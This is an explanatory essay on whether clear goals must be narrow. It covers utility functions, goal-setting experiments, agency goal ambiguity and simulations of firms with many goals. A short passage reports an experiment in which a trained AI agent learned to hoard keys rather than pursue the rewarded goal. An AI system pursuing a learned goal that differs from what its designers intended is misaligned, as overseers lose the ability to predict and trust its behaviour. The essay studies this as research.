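# Whether goal legibility trades off against goal breadth in humans and AI

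## What does it mean for a goal to be legible, and for it to be broad?

In philosophy and computer science, an agent is anything that chooses actions for what they bring about, such as a person, a company or a chess program. An agent's goal is legible when it is easy to state, to check and to infer from what the agent does. A goal is broad when the agent cares about many different things for their own sake, and narrow when it cares about few. These two properties may seem to trade off, so that a legible goal must be narrow. Whether they do depends largely on how the terms are defined, and the answer matters to people who set themselves targets, governments that run agencies and developers who have to decide what an AI system should care about.

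A goal can be legible in three ways, which often occur together but don't have to. The agent may be able to say what its goal is. A third party who knows the goal may be able to check whether the agent has reached it. And an observer who hasn't been told the goal may be able to infer it from the agent's behaviour. A woman who wants to forgive her estranged brother may know exactly what she wants, though nobody else can verify that she has done so. A spy knows his goal and his employers can check whether he has achieved it, but everything he does in public suggests a different goal.

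Public administration scholars are mostly concerned with whether people can check that a goal has been met. *Goals, Ambiguity, and Performance in U.S. Federal Programs and Agencies* (Jung, 2009) contrasts the goal of putting men on the moon with the goal of promoting public welfare. Only the moon goal leaves little room for argument over whether it has been achieved. In robotics, the concern is whether an observer can infer a robot's goal from its plan. *Explicability?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni et al., 2018) defines a plan as legible when it "reduces ambiguity over possible goals".

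A goal's breadth is the number of things an agent values for their own sake. Someone who wants money, a fast car and an expensive suit only to impress one neighbour has a narrow goal, because all three serve the same end. A related idea in moral philosophy is foundational pluralism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* explains as the view that several values exist at the most basic level and no single one subsumes the rest. Breadth applies this idea to what one agent cares about. These values can be hard to count. In the essay *Value systematization*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo separates values, which an agent finds desirable in themselves, from strategies, which it will typically drop once they stop being useful, but he concedes that motivations may not divide clearly into the two. For example, a person who took up running for her health and would now hate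 to stop is somewhere in between.

A goal's scope is how far it reaches across time, place and kinds of situation, which is separate from how many aims it contains. In the standard example, from *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) imagined a machine far more capable than any human, with making paperclips as its top goal. The machine turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. This goal has an extremely wide scope but only one aim. A parent who wants a daughter to be healthy, to learn and to be happy has at least three aims, but their scope is limited to one child.

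The AI safety term "broadly-scoped goals" can cause confusion here because it doesn't refer to how many things an agent values. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) uses it for goals that still hold over long periods, at large scale, across many kinds of task or in situations the agent has never met. Widening a goal's scope can even make the goal simpler. For instance, the paper's example "follow instructions" has fewer restrictions than "follow instructions in English".

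A vague goal does not specify what counts as success. The standard example in psychology is "do your best", which researchers compare with specific targets, such as one Jung cites of 62 correct answers within 30 minutes. Vagueness is independent of breadth. A painter who cares only about beauty has a narrow but vague goal. A parent who has decided that health comes before schooling, and schooling before fun, has a broad goal that is still fairly precise in most family arguments.

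Vagueness and breadth often occur together. The political scientists Ripley and Franklin, whom Jung quotes, called the goals of public programs "diffuse, numerous, and usually fuzzy". But researchers can unintentionally build the connection into their measurements. Jung reviews a study of 115 US federal agencies in which Chun and Rainey defined "priority goal ambiguity" as the leeway in deciding which of several goals comes first. This definition describes vagueness, but they measured it by counting an agency's long-term and annual goals, which is closer to breadth. On that measure, an agency with ten goals in a strict published order scores as more ambiguous than an agency with two unranked goals.

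### Utility functions and reward functions

A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, so that the agent prefers outcomes with higher numbers. In an example from Arbital's reference entry *Utility function*, an agent assigns 0 to no ice cream, 5 to vanilla and 8 to chocolate. When outcomes are uncertain, the agent multiplies each outcome's number by its probability and adds the results. It therefore prefers guaranteed vanilla to a 50 per cent chance of chocolate and otherwise nothing (worth 4), but prefers a 70 per cent chance of chocolate (worth 5.6) to guaranteed vanilla.

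The agent in this example wants ice cream, not utility. The utility numbers describe how strongly it wants one thing compared with another. The agent need not have these numbers in its head, and doubling all of them would not change what it does. So the fact that an agent has a utility function doesn't show that its only goal is to maximise utility, or that it is as narrow as an agent can be.

A reward function also assigns numbers, but it comes from whoever trains or studies the agent. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn by trial and error, the user defines a reward function to encourage some desired behaviour (*Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). Training then adjusts the system so that it collects more reward. Observers also use the term for numbers they ascribe to an agent to explain its behaviour.

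A system may not end up valuing what its reward function rewards. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* describes an experiment in which Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening boxes, each of which required a key. During training there were more boxes than keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. When the researchers tested the agent with more keys than boxes, it kept collecting keys, most of which it could no longer use. The reward function was legible, but the goal the agent had learned was not, at least until the balance of keys and boxes changed.

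### Three agents

Three imaginary agents make the distinctions easier to hold on to.

The *apple agent* values apples and nothing else. Its utility is the number of apples it has.

The *price-list agent* values five goods for their own sake: apples, loaves of bread, candles, books and blankets. It also has fixed exchange rates among them. A loaf is worth two apples to it, a candle three, a book eight and a blanket twenty, so its utility function is

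utility = apples + 2 × loaves + 3 × candles + 8 × books + 20 × blankets.

Given a choice between five apples with a book (13) and four candles (12), it takes the apples and the book.

The *undecided agent* values the same five goods and always prefers more of each to less, but it has no settled rate for trading one for another.

The price-list agent's goal is broad, but it fits on one line and leaves nothing to interpretation. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) quotes Silver and colleagues making the equivalent point about reward, that a single number can represent a weighted combination of objectives. So the trade-off is not true by definition. If legibility and breadth do conflict, it is because of facts about minds, observers or circumstances, which have to be investigated.

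The price-list agent's goal takes longer to write down than the apple agent's. Five goods need four exchange rates, and fifty need forty-nine. Rates can also shift with quantity. Arbital's ice-cream eater values one portion of vanilla at 5, two at 7, three at 7.5, and four at only 3, because the fourth causes a stomach ache. And if the value of each good depended on how much the agent had of every other, a full description of fifty goods would have to cover 1,225 pairs. A broad goal can still be written down, but doing so becomes laborious.

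A goal that is easy to write down may still be hard to infer. Suppose the price-list agent goes to a market where apples and loaves of bread cost one coin each, candles two, books five and blankets sixteen. Bread gives it the most value per coin, so it spends everything on bread, and an onlooker would think it values only bread. If the price of bread doubles, it switches entirely to books. The onlooker would have to watch it buy at many prices to work out the list.

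An agent with exact exchange rates also doesn't always know them. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) built something close to the price-list agent. They trained GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024, on the choices of 100 fictional characters, each choosing between products of one type. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos, and Thor between refrigerators. Each character had five random weights, between −100 and +100, for features such as ceiling height, and chose whichever option had the higher weighted total. The model saw fifty choices per character but never the weights. It still learned them. The weights that the researchers estimated from its later choices correlated at .84 with the originals, where 1 would be a perfect match.

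The researchers then asked the model how heavily it was weighing each feature. Its answers correlated at .54 with the weights it was using, compared with .10 for a model without the training. Training the model on examples of accurate reports raised the correlation to .74. The parallel is loose, since a buyer does not want high ceilings for their own sake the way a parent wants a child's health, and the model was playing a role. Still, outsiders could write these goals down exactly and infer them fairly well from the model's behaviour, while the model itself could only partly state them.

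The undecided agent is a harder case, because no utility function fits it. It has no preference between a book and a blanket, and adding an apple to the book doesn't change that, even though the agent always likes more apples. A utility function would have to give the book and the blanket the same number, and give the book with the apple a higher one. The agent would then prefer the book with the apple to the blanket, but it doesn't.

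The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) illustrates the small improvement argument with Joseph Raz's example of choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, and slightly improving the legal career does not make it seem better than the musical one. Raz thinks it is false that either career is better and false that they are equal, while John Broome prefers to say that it is vague which is better. On both accounts, the agent's goal leaves some choices open.

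Reward functions also exclude goals with incomparable values, as *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) points out. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, conjectured that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising a running total of reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) sets out the conditions under which this conjecture holds. One of them is that the agent can compare any two options, which an agent with incomparable values cannot always do.

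The undecided agent is still partly legible, because one could record which comparisons it can make (it prefers two books to one) and which it cannot. If forced to choose between the book and the blanket, it will presumably take one of them, and an economist who identifies preferences with choices would then say it has a complete ranking. Completeness is automatic on that reading, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) notes, although the agent's ranking might be different next week.

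### What a trade-off would be

Legibility trades off against breadth if an agent that already has as much of both as its circumstances allow can get more of one only by giving up some of the other. Agents below that limit may be able to gain one without losing the other, so their improvement wouldn't be evidence against a trade-off. The painter, for example, could get clearer about what beauty is without caring less about anything, and the undecided agent could settle its exchange rates and still value five goods. (Its values might change in the process, since a person who thinks friendship has no price may lose something by naming one.) A survey finding that most broad agents are hard to read wouldn't establish a trade-off either, because those agents might never have tried to be clear. A better test would compare agents of similar ability that have made similar efforts to be clear, with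 observers who have seen equally much of each.

Ngo's essay gives a reason to expect that breadth will have a downside even then. People who live by several separate moral rules have no systematic way to decide what to do when the rules conflict. Utilitarians, who bring their moral concerns under the single value of welfare, get definite answers in such cases but have to accept conclusions that most people reject. The price-list agent avoids this choice only because it already has its rates. The example does not show where a real agent would get such rates or whether it could keep them.

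The general question divides into four, which may have different answers. First, do people, organisations and AI systems perform better with a single clear goal than with several goals or a vague one? Second, how much more evidence do observers need to work out what an agent wants when it has many values? Third, might training, or an AI system's own reflection, reduce its many values to a few? Fourth, would something like the apple agent end up with more resources or influence than something like the price-list agent if the two had to share a world? The first and fourth answers could differ, since a company might well do better work this year with one target than with five, and still lose over a decade to a rival that cared about more things.

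## Does a clear goal lead to better performance than a vague one?

Psychologists have compared clear goals with vague ones in hundreds of experiments. Most test goal-setting theory, which Edwin Locke set out in the 1960s and later developed with Gary Latham. The theory predicts that people who accept a specific, difficult goal, such as running up a hill seven seconds faster, will perform better than people who have an easy goal or simply try to do their best.

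One of the best-known studies, published by Latham and J. James Baldes in 1975, followed truck drivers who carried logs for a company that had asked them to do their best to fill their trucks. The average load was about 60 per cent of the legal maximum. The researchers then gave the drivers a goal of 94 per cent. The company offered no reward except praise and promised not to punish anyone who fell short. Within a few months the average load had passed 90 per cent.

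Locke and Latham think goals work in four ways. A goal directs people's attention towards whatever counts as progress, makes them try harder and keeps them going for longer. It also leads them to look for better methods. Some of the drivers, for instance, modified their trucks so they could judge the weight of a load before reaching the weighing station. "Do your best" has less effect because a driver with a truck at 60 per cent of the limit can believe he is doing his best.

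The study had no comparison group, so something other than the goal could have changed the drivers' behaviour. Most experiments avoid this problem by randomly giving some people a target and telling the rest to do their best. The participants are usually university students, and the task is often mental, such as finishing a maze in a certain number of moves.

To combine results from different tasks, researchers use a statistic called *d*. It is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary (Mento, Steel and Karren, 1987, *A Meta-Analytic Study of the Effects of Goal Setting on Task Performance*). Suppose students told to do their best solve 50 puzzles on average, with a standard deviation of 10. If students with a target solve 55, *d* is 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

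Locke and Latham's 2002 review gave effect sizes (*d*) of 0.42 to 0.80 for specific, difficult goals compared with "do your best". *Unique Effects of Goal Setting on Behavior Change* (Epton, Currie and Armitage, 2017) combined 384 comparisons covering 16,523 participants and found a smaller *d* of 0.34. In the puzzle example, students with a target would solve an average of 53.4 puzzles instead of 50. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen student with a target would beat one without a target about 60 per cent of the time.

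Epton and colleagues consider their estimate more robust than earlier ones because they excluded correlational studies, searched for unpublished dissertations and included studies that reported no significant effect without giving the data. But they found signs that small studies with disappointing results were missing. When they kept only the larger studies, the estimate was 0.38, so missing studies probably don't explain the effect.

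The gain may be bigger at work than in the laboratory. Mento and colleagues cite a review of field experiments in which goals alone raised productivity by a median of 16 per cent, equivalent to a *d* of about 0.8. Epton and colleagues also found larger effects in workplaces than elsewhere.

In the same meta-analysis, goals had larger effects when people set them in public, and when somebody else monitored progress without giving feedback. So part of the benefit may come from other people being able to check on the goal, not only from the person's own understanding of it. This evidence is weaker than the overall result because it comes from comparing experiments that may have differed in other ways.

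### Is it the clarity or the difficulty?

The truck drivers' new goal was clearer than the old one, but it was also much harder than what they had been doing. Most of the research also changes clarity and difficulty together. Mento and colleagues, who call their variable "goal specificity/difficulty", compared people who had specific, hard goals with people who had general goals, "do your best" instructions or no goal. If the first group does better, it could be because they know exactly what to aim for or because they are aiming higher.

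Separating the effect of a goal's specificity from that of its difficulty requires comparing specific and vague goals that are equally difficult. For example, two groups of students might aim to solve 40 or 60 puzzles, while two others aim to solve "a moderate number" or "a very large number". In their 2002 review, Locke and Latham concluded that specificity does not necessarily raise performance by itself, because a specific goal can be easy. It does make performance less variable, because people have less room to interpret what is wanted. On this view, an employer who sets a clear but easy target will get predictable but not necessarily good results.

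The newer meta-analysis suggests that clarity may help a little more than that. Epton and colleagues found an effect of 0.25 for both easy and moderate goals, and 0.45 for difficult ones. An easy goal requires little or nothing beyond what people usually achieve, so its effect probably doesn't come from aiming higher. About a third of the comparison groups had no "do your best" instruction, so some of the benefit could come from having any goal at all. However, the effect was about the same whether or not the comparison group had this instruction, so telling people to do their best doesn't seem to achieve much.

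From these figures, a specific, easy goal seems to give a little over half the advantage of a specific, difficult one. This estimate is rough because the easy and difficult goals mostly come from different experiments, with different tasks and participants.

These experiments also provide more evidence about clarity than about breadth. The comparisons had an average of 1.35 goals, so most participants were pursuing one target. The targets were temporary, and a student trying to solve 60 puzzles in a laboratory still cares about her friends and her degree. The experiments show what happens when someone with many values takes on a clear task, which is different from having only one value.

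### When vague goals do as well

According to goal-setting theory, specific goals should help less when a task is complex. Reviewers disagree about whether this is true on average. Wood, Mento and Locke found in 1987 that goals affected individuals' performance less on more complex tasks, but Epton and colleagues found no such pattern in the 225 comparisons for which they could rate complexity.

Some individual experiments do show specific goals hurting performance, especially when people have not yet learned how to do the task. In an air traffic control simulation by Kanfer and Ackerman, a performance goal interfered with learning. A beginner needs most of her attention for the rules, and keeping track of a target uses some of it. People concentrating on a target may also be less willing to try other methods, since a failed attempt will lower their score.

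Goal-setting researchers responded by testing learning goals, which specify something to find out instead of a result to achieve. In 1996, Winters and Latham asked students to put together class timetables. Students did best with a target number of timetables when the task was simple, and with a target number of useful strategies to discover when it was complex. This is evidence against performance goals on unfamiliar tasks, but it doesn't support vague goals, because "find four strategies" is as easy to check as "complete ten timetables".

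A review of sport studies did not find the advantage for specific goals that the theory predicts. *The performance and psychological effects of goal setting in sport* (2022) reviewed 27 studies of games including darts, golf and basketball. Specific goals had an effect of 0.37 and vague goals an effect of 0.72. The difference was not statistically significant, so vague goals may not be better.

There are two reasons to be careful with this result. Only five of the 27 studies were classed as randomised, and athletes in the comparison groups may have set their own goals. A darts player asked to do his best will probably remember his last score and try to beat it. He then has a specific goal that the researchers don't know about, so comparing the groups will understate the difference between specific and vague goals.

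The same review found a much larger difference between kinds of goal. Process goals, which concern how to carry out an action, such as keeping the elbow still while throwing a dart, had an effect of 1.36. Outcome goals, such as winning, had an effect of only 0.09, even though winning is about as easy to check as a goal can be. Knowing what counts as winning doesn't help an athlete decide what to do with her elbow. Here, guidance on how to act seems to matter more for performance than being able to check whether the goal was met.

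Exercise researchers have also tested "open goals", such as seeing how far one can walk in six minutes. These goals are vague because no particular distance counts as success, even though distance is easy to measure. Hawkins and colleagues reported in 2020 that active adults walked further with a specific target, whereas adults who got little exercise walked further with an open goal. This may be because inactive people who are given a target think about how far they might fall short, while with an open goal they can see any distance as an achievement. If so, the best degree of clarity depends on the person as well as the task.

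### What specific goals make people overlook

Goals work partly by directing attention, so people pay less attention to other things. Epton and colleagues found an effect of 0.37 when researchers measured exactly what the goal was about. The effect fell to 0.18 when they measured something related, such as the weight of people whose goal was to resist certain foods. For outcomes only marginally related to the goal, it was 0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. So an employer who wants something broader than the target may get only about half the benefit.

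People with a specific goal may also neglect things they would otherwise have done. *Goals Gone Wild* (Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2009) describes an experiment by Staw and Boettger (1990), who asked students to proofread a paragraph that would supposedly appear in a brochure for their business college. The paragraph contained grammatical mistakes and some blatant content errors. The researchers told some students to correct the grammar, others to correct the content, and the rest to do their best. Those told to do their best were more likely than the others to correct both kinds of error.

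The vague instruction worked because the students already knew what a good brochure looks like, and a specific goal gave them less reason to use that knowledge. But the experiment compared a clear, narrow goal with a vague, broad one, so we can't tell whether clarity or breadth made the difference. A clear goal that covered both grammar and content might have worked at least as well. Whoever sets such a goal, though, has to think of both kinds of error beforehand, while a student told to do her best can notice a problem that nobody anticipated.

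Ordóñez and colleagues argue that this sort of damage is common and serious. They cite the American retailer Sears, which in the early 1990s gave its car repair staff a sales quota of $147 an hour. Staff responded by overcharging customers and doing unnecessary repairs. They also cite the Ford Pinto, which management wanted to weigh less than 2,000 pounds, cost less than $2,000 and go on sale in 1970. Managers signed off on safety checks that nobody had carried out, and the fuel tank was prone to catch fire in a collision.

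They also cite experimental work by Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma, who found that people with a specific, challenging goal were more likely to misreport their results, especially when they had narrowly missed the target. In other researchers' experiments, such goals led people to choose riskier gambles, and negotiators with ambitious targets more often failed to reach a deal. Ordóñez and colleagues conclude that managers should treat goal setting like a prescription drug, with careful doses and close supervision.

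Locke and Latham published an angry reply. As CBS News' *When Academics Go Wild* reported, they accused the critics of relying too much on anecdotes and advised them to "abandon their roles as reporters with an axe to grind". They accepted the finding about cheating but asked whether it was typical. They also pointed out that they were among the first to warn managers about the dangers of setting goals.

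The objection to anecdotes is partly right. The article includes Sears and Ford because things went wrong, and nobody counted the companies that set similar targets without trouble. The cases show how a goal can cause harm, but not how often it does. Both companies' targets were also narrow as well as clear. Ford set targets for weight, price and launch date but not for safety.

The critics also gave a good answer in *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild* (2009), where they agreed that cheating was not a typical finding and said that this was their point. Most laboratory tasks give participants no opportunity to cheat, take unhealthy risks or neglect something the researchers are not measuring. A thousand such experiments could find that goals raise performance without revealing these harms. There is a similar gap in the meta-analysis by Epton and colleagues. Companies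 often tie pay to targets, but only seven of its 384 comparisons combined goals with incentives.

Latham and Locke replied again in *Science and Ethics* (2009). Its subtitle states the real disagreement, which is about what should count as evidence against using goals. If the critics must prove that goals do harm, they still have little evidence. But the critics believe a few disasters can outweigh many small improvements, and if they are right, the average effect on performance is the wrong measure.

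### Clear goals in government

Government agencies pursue goals for years, often under laws that leave a lot open to interpretation, so they might be a better guide to the effects of vagueness than hour-long laboratory experiments. According to Jung, almost all the early empirical studies failed to support many scholars' long-standing claim that vague goals make public agencies perform worse. Those studies relied largely on surveys, in which government managers rated their organisations' goals about as clear as private managers rated theirs.

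Chun and Rainey (2005), in *Goal ambiguity and organizational performance in US Federal agencies*, measured ambiguity without relying on managers' opinions. Directive ambiguity is the leeway an agency has in turning its mission into specific actions, and evaluative ambiguity is the leeway in judging its progress. An agency scores higher on evaluative ambiguity if its performance indicators are subjective, or if they count work done instead of results, such as inspections instead of accidents.

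They compared these scores with a survey of federal employees conducted in 2000. Agencies with more directive or evaluative ambiguity had lower ratings for managerial effectiveness, customer service, productivity and quality of work. Agencies with more priority ambiguity, which they measured by counting each agency's goals, also had lower ratings for managerial effectiveness.

Employees may not be good judges of their own agency's performance, so Jung used other measures. He took the White House budget office's ratings of 767 federal programs, and he calculated how far the programs of 97 agencies had achieved their stated goals. Vaguer goals were again associated with worse performance. But the budget office's ratings depended partly on whether a program had specific performance measures, so they partly measured how clear a program's goals were.

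A deeper difficulty is that some jobs are both easier to specify and easier to do. An agency that posts pension cheques can state its goal precisely and will usually achieve it, whereas an agency that promotes democracy abroad can do neither. Rewriting the second agency's mission statement would not make its job easier. Legislators who disagree about a program could produce the same pattern by giving it a vague mandate and too little money. Causation could also run the other way, since an agency that expects to fail has a reason to keep its targets vague. Researchers can adjust for differences between agencies, such as size, age or type of work, but only for those they have thought of and measured.

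More recent data have similar limits. Jeong and Song (2025), in *Navigating ambiguity in crisis*, analysed survey responses from 6,552 South Korean public employees in 2019 and 2020, and found a stronger negative link between goal ambiguity and performance during the COVID-19 pandemic. Clear goals may matter more when circumstances change quickly and staff can't rely on routine. But the pandemic also changed workloads, budgets and morale, and exhausted employees may judge everything about their agency more negatively. Testing whether clarity itself helps would require something closer to a laboratory experiment, such as an agency giving clearer goals to randomly chosen offices and comparing them with the rest.

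## Do people and firms do worse with several goals than with one?

Most participants in the goal-setting experiments had a single target, so we can learn little from those experiments about people pursuing several goals at once. People with more goals have to divide their time, money and attention among them, so each goal is likely to get less. Less obviously, giving people more reasons to save money could make them save less.

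*The Fewer the Better* (Soman and Zhao, 2011) found that people can do worse with several goals than with one. The study included 83 households in a small Indian town, most earning between $30 and $45 every two weeks. A financial planner and a social worker visited each family to help it manage its money. They told some families that saving would help pay for their children's education, told others that it would help pay for education, health care and retirement, and gave the rest no particular reason to save. Half of the families also got an envelope for their savings. It showed a child if they had one goal, and a child, a hospital and an old couple if they had three.

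Over the next six months, families with one goal saved 9.24 per cent of their income and families with three saved 5.79 per cent, according to Zhao (2018), in *Choice Architecture in Consumer Financial Decisions*. For a family earning $40 a fortnight, that is about $48 compared with $30. Among families without envelopes, those with three goals still saved more than those with no goal (5.28 per cent compared with 3.54 per cent).

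The researchers suggest that people with several goals keep thinking about which one matters most. Money saved for school fees can't go toward retirement, and a family that hasn't decided between them may put off saving for either. A family with one goal can go straight to working out how to save.

Three further experiments supported this explanation. The participants were people on an executive training course in Canada and members of market research panels in Hong Kong and India, according to the economist David McKenzie in the World Bank's *Marketing saving*. The advantage of a single goal disappeared when the researchers prompted people to think about how they would save, for instance what they would invest in. The advantage was greatest for people with little money left after basic expenses, who face the hardest choices. Several goals could work as well as one if the researchers presented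 them as serving the same larger goal.

McKenzie warns against generalising from such small and unusual samples. The Indian households were split among five groups of about 17 each. Like the goal-setting experiments, the Indian experiment changed what people concentrated on, not how many things they valued, since the families who heard only about education presumably still cared about their health and their old age.

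### Planning for six things at once

If several goals leave people unsure what to do, making plans might help. One simple kind of plan, called an implementation intention, specifies when, where and how to act. For example, someone who wants to finish a manuscript might decide to start writing whenever she sits down at her computer. Gollwitzer (2015), in *Setting One's Mind on Action*, cites a meta-analysis of nearly a hundred studies in which such plans had an average effect (*d*) of 0.61, larger than most estimates of the effect of having a specific goal.

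In *Too Much of a Good Thing*, Dalton and Spiller (2012) tested whether plans still help when people have many goals. They gave participants a list of either one or six everyday good deeds, such as reading for pleasure, calling a friend or eating a healthy meal. Half the participants planned how, when and where they would do each activity, while the others only committed to the list.

In a five-day study, planning helped people who had one activity to do. Among people with six, those who planned did slightly worse than those who didn't, the psychologist Art Markman explained in HuffPost. A second study, using a computer task, had similar results, according to Medical Xpress' *When does planning interfere with achieving our goals?* (2012).

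Dalton and Spiller think that planning six activities makes people notice how hard it will be to fit them all in, which weakens their commitment. A further study supports this. Steve Martin, who writes about persuasion, reports that people with six tasks completed more of them if the researchers told them, before they planned, that other people had ten. The tasks took just as long either way, so part of the problem must have been discouragement rather than lack of time.

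These results don't show that people with long lists achieve less overall. Someone who finishes four of the six tasks on her list has a lower completion rate than someone who finishes her only task, but she has done four times as many. The savings experiment is stronger evidence against multiple goals because the researchers measured total savings, and families with three goals saved less in total.

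Conflict between goals seems to have a similar effect outside experiments. In 1988 the psychologists Robert Emmons and Laura King reported that students spent more time thinking about conflicting personal goals but were less likely to act on them. This was a correlation, and people might also think more about goals that are hard to act on for other reasons.

### Goal shielding

People partly avoid these problems by suppressing thoughts of their other goals while they pursue one, which psychologists call goal shielding. In a 2002 study by James Shah, Ron Friedman and Arie Kruglanski, participants who were briefly shown a word for one of their goals took longer to recognise words for their other goals. The effect was stronger in people who were more committed to the first goal, and weaker when the other goals would help them achieve it.

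Goal shielding lets a person with many values act for a while as if she had only one. A mother finishing a report may not think about her children for an hour, but she will probably abandon the report if their school phones. She gets some of the benefit of a narrow goal without caring about fewer things. The danger is that nothing will interrupt her when it should. The students in the last section who concentrated on correcting grammar had nothing to redirect their attention, and they missed blatant errors of content.

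### Can anyone maximise two things at once?

Many firms have far more than six goals. The management scholar Marshall Meyer found that firms commonly have fifty or sixty top-level performance measures, covering finance, customers, internal processes and so on. *Hoping for A to Z While Rewarding Only A* (Ethiraj and Levinthal, 2009) contrasts this with the economist Michael Jensen's view that multiple goals make reasoned decisions impossible.

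Jensen wrote in 2001 that it is "logically impossible to maximize in more than one dimension", unless the goals rank every option in the same order, as profit in dollars and profit in cents do. He argued that a manager who has to maximise current profits, market share and future growth will have no reasoned way to decide between them, and that the firm will become confused and lose out to its competitors.

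Suppose a manager has to choose between two plans. Plan A would bring in $10 million of profit and four extra percentage points of market share, and plan B would bring in $8 million and seven points. If her only instruction is to maximise both profit and market share, she can't tell which plan to choose. But if her employer adds that each point of market share is worth $1 million, plan A is worth $14 million and plan B is worth $15 million, so she should choose plan B.

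A weighted sum of several goals is a single quantity, so an agent with fixed exchange rates between her goals can in principle maximise it. Jensen's argument applies only to agents without such rates. He showed that a manager needs some way to settle conflicts between goals, not that a manager needs to have only one goal. Exchange rates are one way to settle them, but a firm could instead maximise profit among the plans that keep its accident rate below a certain level.

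A better argument for Jensen's conclusion is that real managers don't know the exchange rates and couldn't easily work them out. Ethiraj and Levinthal give the example of a salesperson deciding whether to phone a potential customer. Even if everyone in the firm wants only to maximise long-term cash flow, she can't calculate how much one call will add to it. So the firm gives her more immediate targets, such as finding new customers and keeping existing ones, and time she spends on one isn't available for the other.

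A firm that wants new customers only for the sake of cash has a narrow goal, even if it has many targets. Research on firms with multiple goals is therefore often about how many targets they have rather than how many things they value. It is still relevant to breadth, because an agent that valued many things for their own sake would have the same difficulty combining them. People find this hard even in the easiest cases. For example, they keep separate mental budgets for clothes and entertainment, although a dollar is worth the same in both.

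### Why a firm with many goals might stop changing

Ethiraj and Levinthal used a computer simulation to study a firm whose managers can't combine their goals. The firm makes 24 decisions, each with two options, such as finding customers through cold calls or through referrals. Every decision affects every goal. The program picks each effect at random between 0 and 1, separately for each goal, so an option that is good for sales could be good or bad for quality. The firm's score on a goal is the average of the 24 effects, and its overall score is the average across its goals.

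In each round, the firm tries switching one decision to the other option. It keeps the change only if performance improves on at least one goal and worsens on none. The results are averages over 250 runs of 250 rounds each. A firm that never changed anything would score about 0.5.

A bakery example shows how restrictive this rule is. The owner wants higher profits, happier customers and happier staff, and she has scored the effect of each of the four changes she is considering.

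| Change | Profit | Customers | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open an hour earlier | +3 | +2 | −2 |
| Install a self-service till | +2 | −2 | +1 |
| Offer free samples | −1 | +3 | −1 |
| Let staff choose their shifts | −1 | −1 | +3 |

Each of the four changes harms at least one goal, so she makes none of them. If she made all four, profit would rise by 3 points, customer satisfaction by 2 and staff satisfaction by 1. She therefore does worse on all three goals by rejecting every change that harms any of them.

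Suppose she pursues only profit. She opens earlier and installs the till, which together raise profit by 5 points, leave customer satisfaction unchanged and lower staff satisfaction by 1. Her total across the three goals is 4 points higher than if she had tried to protect them all, because the side effects on customers and staff mostly cancel out while the gains in profit add up.

She could also give each goal to a different manager. One sets the opening hours and chooses the till with only profit in mind. Another decides about samples based only on what customers want, and a third decides about shifts based only on what staff want. Between them they make all four changes, although nobody has considered more than one goal. This works unusually well because each manager controls the decisions that matter most to her own goal. The simulated firm gains less because its decisions are not matched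 to its managers' goals this closely.

Or she could pursue the goals in turn. She begins with profit, opening earlier and installing the till. When she turns to customers, she removes the till and offers samples. When she turns to staff, she brings back the till, stops the samples, returns to the old opening hours and lets staff choose their shifts. She ends up 2 points better off overall than if she had done nothing, but she keeps undoing her earlier work.

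The simulated firm behaves like the bakery owner. It reached a score of about 0.66 with one goal and 0.58 with two, and it made no progress with eight. At the start, a random change has an even chance of benefiting any one goal, so it has a one in four chance of benefiting two goals and a one in 256 chance of benefiting eight. A firm with eight goals and 24 unconnected decisions will find no acceptable change about nine times out of ten.

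The table below compares this firm with one that attends to a single goal and one that can add up all its goals. It shows the average score each would reach across all the goals, calculated from the model's rules and assuming that a firm's decisions don't affect one another.

| Number of goals | Allows no goal to suffer | Attends to one goal | Adds the goals up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
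| 2 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.56 |

Even the firm that adds up its goals has a lower average when it has more of them, because few options are good for eight goals at once. With eight goals its average is 0.56 instead of 0.67, and no decision method could avoid that loss. The firm that lets no goal get worse loses another 0.06 because it can't make trade-offs, and attending to one goal recovers about a third of that 0.06.

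The table also shows why comparing a one-goal firm with an eight-goal firm can be misleading. The one-goal firm scores 0.67 only because the score leaves out its effects on the other seven things. Judged on all eight, it scores 0.52, which is worse than the firm that pursues all eight and can add them up. An agent that values eight things therefore has good reason to learn to make trade-offs among them rather than wish it had only one goal.

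Ethiraj and Levinthal also simulated more realistic firms, in which decisions affect one another and are divided among four departments. Firms that tried to protect every goal again made no progress when they had eight goals. Firms did better if they concentrated on one goal, divided the goals among departments, or rotated through the goals. These three methods worked about equally well with four goals, but dividing the goals worked best with eight, because the departments together covered all eight. When firms rotated, their overall score dropped sharply each time they changed goals, and those that changed too often didn't have time to make much progress.

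Concentrating on one goal worked best when progress on it tended to help the others. When the goals tended to conflict, concentrating on one did harm, and rotating among them worked better. Ethiraj and Levinthal cite Komatsu, a Japanese manufacturer of earth-moving equipment, as a real example of rotation. It concentrated on quality in the early 1960s, on costs from 1965 to 1970 and then on expansion abroad. It returned to costs in the late 1970s and began widening its product range in the early 1980s.

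Ethiraj and Levinthal accept that if managers could add up a decision's effects on all their goals, the problem would be trivial and most of their results would not hold. They have good evidence that people find this difficult, but they assume something stronger, that managers reject a large gain on one goal if it brings a tiny loss on another. Few real managers are that cautious, and with even a rough exchange rate between goals they could accept many changes that the simulated firm rejects.

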